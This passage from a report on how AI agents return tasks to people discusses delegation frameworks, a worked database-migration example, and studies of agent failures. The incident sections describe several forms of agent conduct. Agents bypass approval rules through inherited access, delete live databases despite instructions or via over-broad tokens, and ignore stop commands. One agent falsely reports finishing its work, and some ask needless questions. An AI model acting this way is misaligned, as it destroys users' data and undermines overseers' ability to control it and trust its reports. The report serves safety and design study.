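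The scoring of interventions couldn't reveal such mistakes either, because it treated the formula's prediction as correct. If a participant took back a decision that the formula had scored too low, the intervention counted as unnecessary.

Even a formula that fits the ratings perfectly can misjudge what a particular person would consider sensitive. If half the raters give a situation 2 points and the other half give it 6, the average is 4, so the more autonomous agent keeps the decision even though half the raters consider it extremely sensitive. The triage agents considered individual values, but only through a few questions about patients' personal characteristics. An agent could instead hand a decision to a person whenever raters strongly disagree about it, but this would interrupt people more often.

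A better test would plant errors in the agent's information and measure how many of the decisions it should have handed over are taken back by people. The agents in these studies followed fixed rules, so researchers could control such errors exactly. An agent based on a language model could consider details that no formula includes, but its mistakes might be harder to predict.

More recent work uses more realistic robots and more capable agents, but has not yet moved closer to that test. Verhagen's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes a firefighting robot that proposes where to go next, explains why and steers itself there. This could help when smoke makes it hard to steer by camera, but the robot does not allocate moral decisions. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) examines whether agents based on language models involve a person more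 when that person is better at the task. It uses a maze with no moral stakes and warns against using its findings to justify less human oversight of consequential decisions.

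## How do AI agents that do software and office work hand tasks back?

In the firefighting experiment, participants watched the agent work and could step in at once, but someone who gives a software or office task to an AI agent built on a language model often turns to other work. The agent can write and run code, edit files, send email and spend money, and it may take many steps before it reports back. If it gets stuck, it has to hand the task to a person who may be in a meeting or asleep.

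These tasks can be long. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours.

Ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. Models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI result includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's 50% standard is less strict, but Naam calculates that even benchmark-based estimates for 80% success are 33 to 41 times as long. Decrypt's *Google Says AI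 Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. People who work with AI agents should expect to take work back regularly, unlike most pilots, who rarely experience an engine failure.

A programmer who takes over a half-finished project from an agent has more to catch up on than a driver who takes over a car, who can see much of what matters through the windscreen. The programmer needs to know which files the agent changed, what it tried and abandoned, and what it assumed. An early misreading may have affected hours of later work, since agents' errors tend to come in clusters. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that raw logs list an agent's actions in order but don't organise them around what the person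 asked for. The agent's own summary is easier to read but may be false. One user they cite found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had.

Software has an advantage over cars and aircraft because it can often stop without danger, and computers can store earlier versions of files. But nobody can take back an email that a customer has already read.

### A proposed cycle for reassigning tasks

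Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a general procedure for reassigning work among people and AI agents. The three work at Google DeepMind. In their framework, whoever assigned a task keeps watching for reasons to change the arrangement. External triggers mostly arise outside the agent's own work:

- the person changes the task or adds a constraint;
- the person cancels the task;
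- something the agent needs becomes unavailable or more expensive;
- a more urgent task needs the same resources;
- a security system detects a potentially harmful action by the agent.

Internal triggers concern how the agent is doing:

- it works too slowly or otherwise falls below the agreed standard;
- it exceeds its budget or finds that it needs a larger one;
- an intermediate result fails a check;
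- it stops responding.

The distinction helps in choosing a response. Reassigning the task to a different agent might help if the first one is slow, but not if the database is broken, because the new agent would face the same problem. An agent that has stopped responding is harder to diagnose, because a crash and a lost network connection can look the same to a remote observer.

After a trigger, the cycle runs roughly as follows:

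1. The delegator, meaning the person or agent that assigned the task, detects the problem.
2. It looks for the cause.
3. It works out how soon it has to respond and compares the possible responses.
4. It changes the agent's settings, gives part of the task to someone else, or divides the whole job up again. It can also pass the problem to a person.
5. It goes back to monitoring.

An urgent problem leaves no time for the comparison in the third step, so someone must have prepared the response beforehand. If someone can undo a failed subtask, the software may reassign it automatically. If the task is critical and its effects are irreversible, Tomašev and colleagues call for immediate termination or a referral to a person. These two responses can have very different results. Terminating an agent halfway through paying salaries would leave half the staff unpaid, while referring the problem to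 someone who doesn't answer might leave the agent waiting until after payday.

The framework also accounts for the work a team wastes by switching partway through a task. Without restraints, two barely qualified agents might pass a task back and forth, as the warehouse robot and the employee did under a single threshold. The proposed restraints include a waiting period between reassignments and higher fees for frequent reassignment. The procedure would not apply to short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because its overhead could exceed their value.

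This proposal is untested. Nobody has compared teams that follow the cycle with teams that don't, and the proposal gives no values for the waiting periods or fees. Much of the framework also assumes a market in which agents bid for tasks under automatically enforced contracts, which is very different from one employee using one coding agent. The list of triggers and the emphasis on reversibility would be useful even without the market.

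### A migration that stops halfway

In a hypothetical case, the warehouse company has an agent move its stock records to a new database overnight. The agent copies 40,000 records in 40 batches of 1,000, and the database saves each batch completely or not at all. The agent is also emailing 30 suppliers their new reference codes. At 2:14 am, while saving batch 24, it loses the connection to the new database.

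The trigger is external, so replacing the agent wouldn't help. The agent can reasonably try to reconnect for ten minutes, but it shouldn't look for another password or a different way in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that shows the danger. A coding agent doing routine work on a test system used an access token that was issued for managing domain names but also permitted deletion. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted a company's live database and the backups stored with it.

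If the connection doesn't come back, each part of the migration needs different treatment.

| Part of the job | State at 2:14 am | Can someone undo it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches 1 to 23 | Saved in the new database | Yes, because the old database still has the originals | Leave them alone |
| Batch 24 | Unknown | Yes, once the connection returns | Check whether it is there before copying it again |
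| Batches 25 to 40 | Not started | Nothing to undo | Pause |
| Emails to suppliers | 12 of 30 sent | No, the company can only send corrections | Pause, and list who received one |
| Moving staff to the new database | Not started | Yes, but less easily once they enter new stock | Pause |
| Deleting the old database | Not started | Only from a separate backup | Wait for a person's approval |

Batch 24 is the easiest to get wrong. The new database may have saved it just before the connection dropped, in which case only the confirmation is missing. An agent that assumed the save had failed and copied the batch again could create 1,000 duplicates.

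The agent should also pause the emails, even though they don't need the database connection, because suppliers would otherwise start using codes that staff can't look up yet. It can still search the old records for errors as long as it doesn't change them. Staff can keep using the old database, so the company is in a safe fallback state and the agent doesn't need to wake anyone. The agent has to note when it copied each batch, because some copies will become outdated if staff enter or move stock during the pause.

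Whether the agent should wake someone depends on what will happen by morning. If the old database will still work, a message read at 8 am is soon enough, but if the company's licence for it expires at 6 am, the agent should call at once, while there is still time to decide what to do.

The message should tell the person:

- what failed, and when;
- what the agent finished, and what is uncertain;
- which effects nobody can reverse, in this case the 12 emails;
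- what is still running, and what will happen if nobody replies;
- the choices, with the time each would take.

If each batch takes five minutes, copying the remaining 17 would take 85 minutes after the connection returns, while starting again would take 200. Resuming is better unless the copied records are faulty. The person should be able to check the records against a count from each database rather than rely on the agent's account of what it copied.

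### What the incident records contain

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in 695 AI incidents between 2016 and 2026, which they found in two public collections and checked against news reports. They sorted the failures into 12 types and recorded how independently each system was working. In 453 cases, the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system took the lead, and people only assigned the work, approved proposals or watched.

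All 12 types of failure occurred at both levels. Four of them concern a person's ability to limit, stop or reverse what an agent does.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Of these, with the system in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but too late to prevent its effect | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 |
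| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 42 | 20 |

Their main practical finding is that people needed controls somewhere between full delegation and switching the agent off, and few interfaces offered any. When a design tool from the software company Figma kept producing copies of Apple's weather app, Figma disabled the whole feature. When people did regain control, they often had to do it from outside the interface they normally used. One user saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop. The commands had no effect, so she had to go to her computer to end the program. By then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

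Instructions written in advance didn't reliably limit agents either. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database even though the user had told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition may not stop it. Setting the database to reject the agent's command will block the action, provided that the agent can't change the database's settings.

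These records can't show how common such failures are, because incidents reach the collections when journalists or users publicise them, and a person calmly pausing an agent and correcting it isn't newsworthy. The same selection weakens the finding about controls. Wang and colleagues inferred it from cases that went wrong rather than from a survey of products on the market, so products with good intermediate controls may be missing because they cause fewer incidents. The collection also includes voice assistants and companion chatbots, which have little in common with an agent that migrates a database. Still, the cases establish that a stop button can fail, so designers should test it while the agent is busy.

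### What users report and how they recover

Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for descriptions of agents handling a task in a way the user didn't expect. The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 types. In a comparison with human labels, the model was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

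Several types concern when an agent gives a task back.

| Failure | Reports | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| It hands the task back before finishing | 301 | 4.5% |
| It takes a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asks when it should have carried on | 81 | 1.2% |

The most common complaint, both in the table and in the whole collection, is that agents didn't hand back tasks when they should have. A limit on time or repeated attempts would catch many of these cases without the agent having to recognise that it was stuck.

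Complaints about missing questions outnumber complaints about unnecessary ones by more than three to one. People are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a needless question, so this ratio doesn't show that agents ask too rarely. Neither Mittal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues counted how often agents stop to ask or how often people interrupt them. Such counts would be as hard to interpret as counts of a supervisor's overrides, because a person who never interrupts might have an excellent agent.

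The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers. Each rated scenarios showing five of the 23 types of failure. Participants considered unnecessary questions among the least serious, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they were rating a single scenario, and such questions may become exhausting if an agent asks 50 a day. The failures that participants rated as most serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. One example was taking a consequential step without asking.

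Participants often described recovering by discarding the agent's work. One listed every change the agent had made, discarded them all and redid the repair by hand. Another stopped an agent that had made a design too complicated and left its work out of the project. Both rated the failure as barely serious or not serious at all, and both said they were likely to delegate again. Ratings of seriousness can therefore leave out considerable effort spent taking over from the agent.

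For the longer term, participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed giving the agent better instructions (36% of their remedies). Others restricted its permissions or checked its work themselves. The second participant now tells the agent not to write code until they agree on a design, limits its time and number of attempts, and requires approval before it expands the task.

Better instructions are easy to write, but agents may not follow them. Ignored instructions were the second most common complaint on Reddit, at 13.0% of failures. Agents may be getting better at following instructions, since complaints about departures from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of all reported failures over the 18 months, while complaints about wasted time and resources rose. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions, which takes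 more effort to set up than writing instructions but works even if the agent ignores them.

### Approval, questions, takeover and undo

An agent can involve a person before a risky step, when it is unsure, or when it reaches something only the person should do. It can also save its work at checkpoints so that the person can go back to them later.

| Method | Must the person be there? | Suits | How it can fail |
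|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before irreversible steps | Yes | A few grave actions | The person approves by reflex, or the risky step isn't on the list |
| Questions under uncertainty | Yes, unless the agent asks them all at the start | Unclear requests | The agent is confident and wrong, or waits all night for an answer |
| The person takes over the screen | Yes | Logins, payments and single awkward steps | The screen doesn't show what the agent did earlier |
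| Checkpoints with undo | No | Code, files and database records | The effect has left the computer, or nobody notices the mistake |

The main weakness of approval is fatigue. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day, two of which are harmful mistakes. If it asks before every change and the person spends 30 seconds on each request, the approvals take 100 minutes a day. Most people would soon start approving requests without reading them. If they then noticed only one harmful change in ten, they would stop an average of one mistake every five days.

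If the agent asked only before irreversible changes, it might make ten requests a day. The person could read them carefully in five minutes and might notice 90% of the harmful changes. If one of the two daily mistakes was irreversible, the person would stop 0.9 mistakes a day on average, and could undo the other mistake if they found it. Asking less often would prevent more harm and save an hour and a half.

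This depends on correctly identifying the irreversible steps, and some of them look harmless. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that set out to clear one project's temporary files but deleted a whole section of the user's disk. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. A list of dangerous-sounding requests would not have included "clear the cache", so it is safer to base the rule on what a command can do, and to treat a command as irreversible if nobody is sure whether it can be undone.

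The approval rule also has to apply to the agent. In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's special access, which let it bypass the company's rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. The agent deleted and rebuilt a system, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting access to sensitive systems only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. In the migration, the agent wouldn't have the password for deleting the old database until someone at the company approved the deletion, so it couldn't go ahead on its own even if it misjudged the risk.

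An agent interrupts people less if it asks its questions before they leave. Mittal and colleagues suggest a "dry run", in which the agent previews the whole job and the person corrects the plan. The warehouse manager could decide in advance whether a lost connection justifies a phone call. Some questions will still come up later, but the agent can often continue with work that doesn't depend on the answers. Someone who supervises several agents may still get many questions at once, as the robotaxi helpers did.

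Taking over the screen works well for a step such as entering card details, because the person can see the page and finish the step directly. It works less well for diagnosing a failure, because a payment page may look normal even though the agent put the wrong item in the basket 20 minutes earlier. The software also has to stop the agent from typing while the person has control.

Checkpoints suit an absent user best, since they don't require attention until something goes wrong. The copies have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, which is easy to overlook, as the nine-second deletion shows. Checkpoints also can't undo an agent's effects on other people. In the incident records, one agent testing what a gym's booking system would let it do removed another member from a waiting list, and couldn't restore the member's place when the user asked.

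For most office work, it seems best to use checkpoints for steps the computer can undo and require a person's approval only for the few it can't. This focuses the person's attention where it is most useful, but it leaves a lot of reversible work unchecked, so faulty code can go unnoticed until it is hard to reverse. An agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went into use with the flaw, and one exposed over 18,000 user records. An automatic test of who could log in might have caught the flaw while fixing it still only required changing a file.

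When the person returns a task, the agent needs a handover as well. If the warehouse manager repairs the connection and copies batch 24 by hand, an agent that relies on its old notes may copy the batch again. The agent should compare the two databases before it resumes, and the manager should tell it about anything the comparison wouldn't reveal, such as a phone call telling the 12 suppliers to keep using their old codes.
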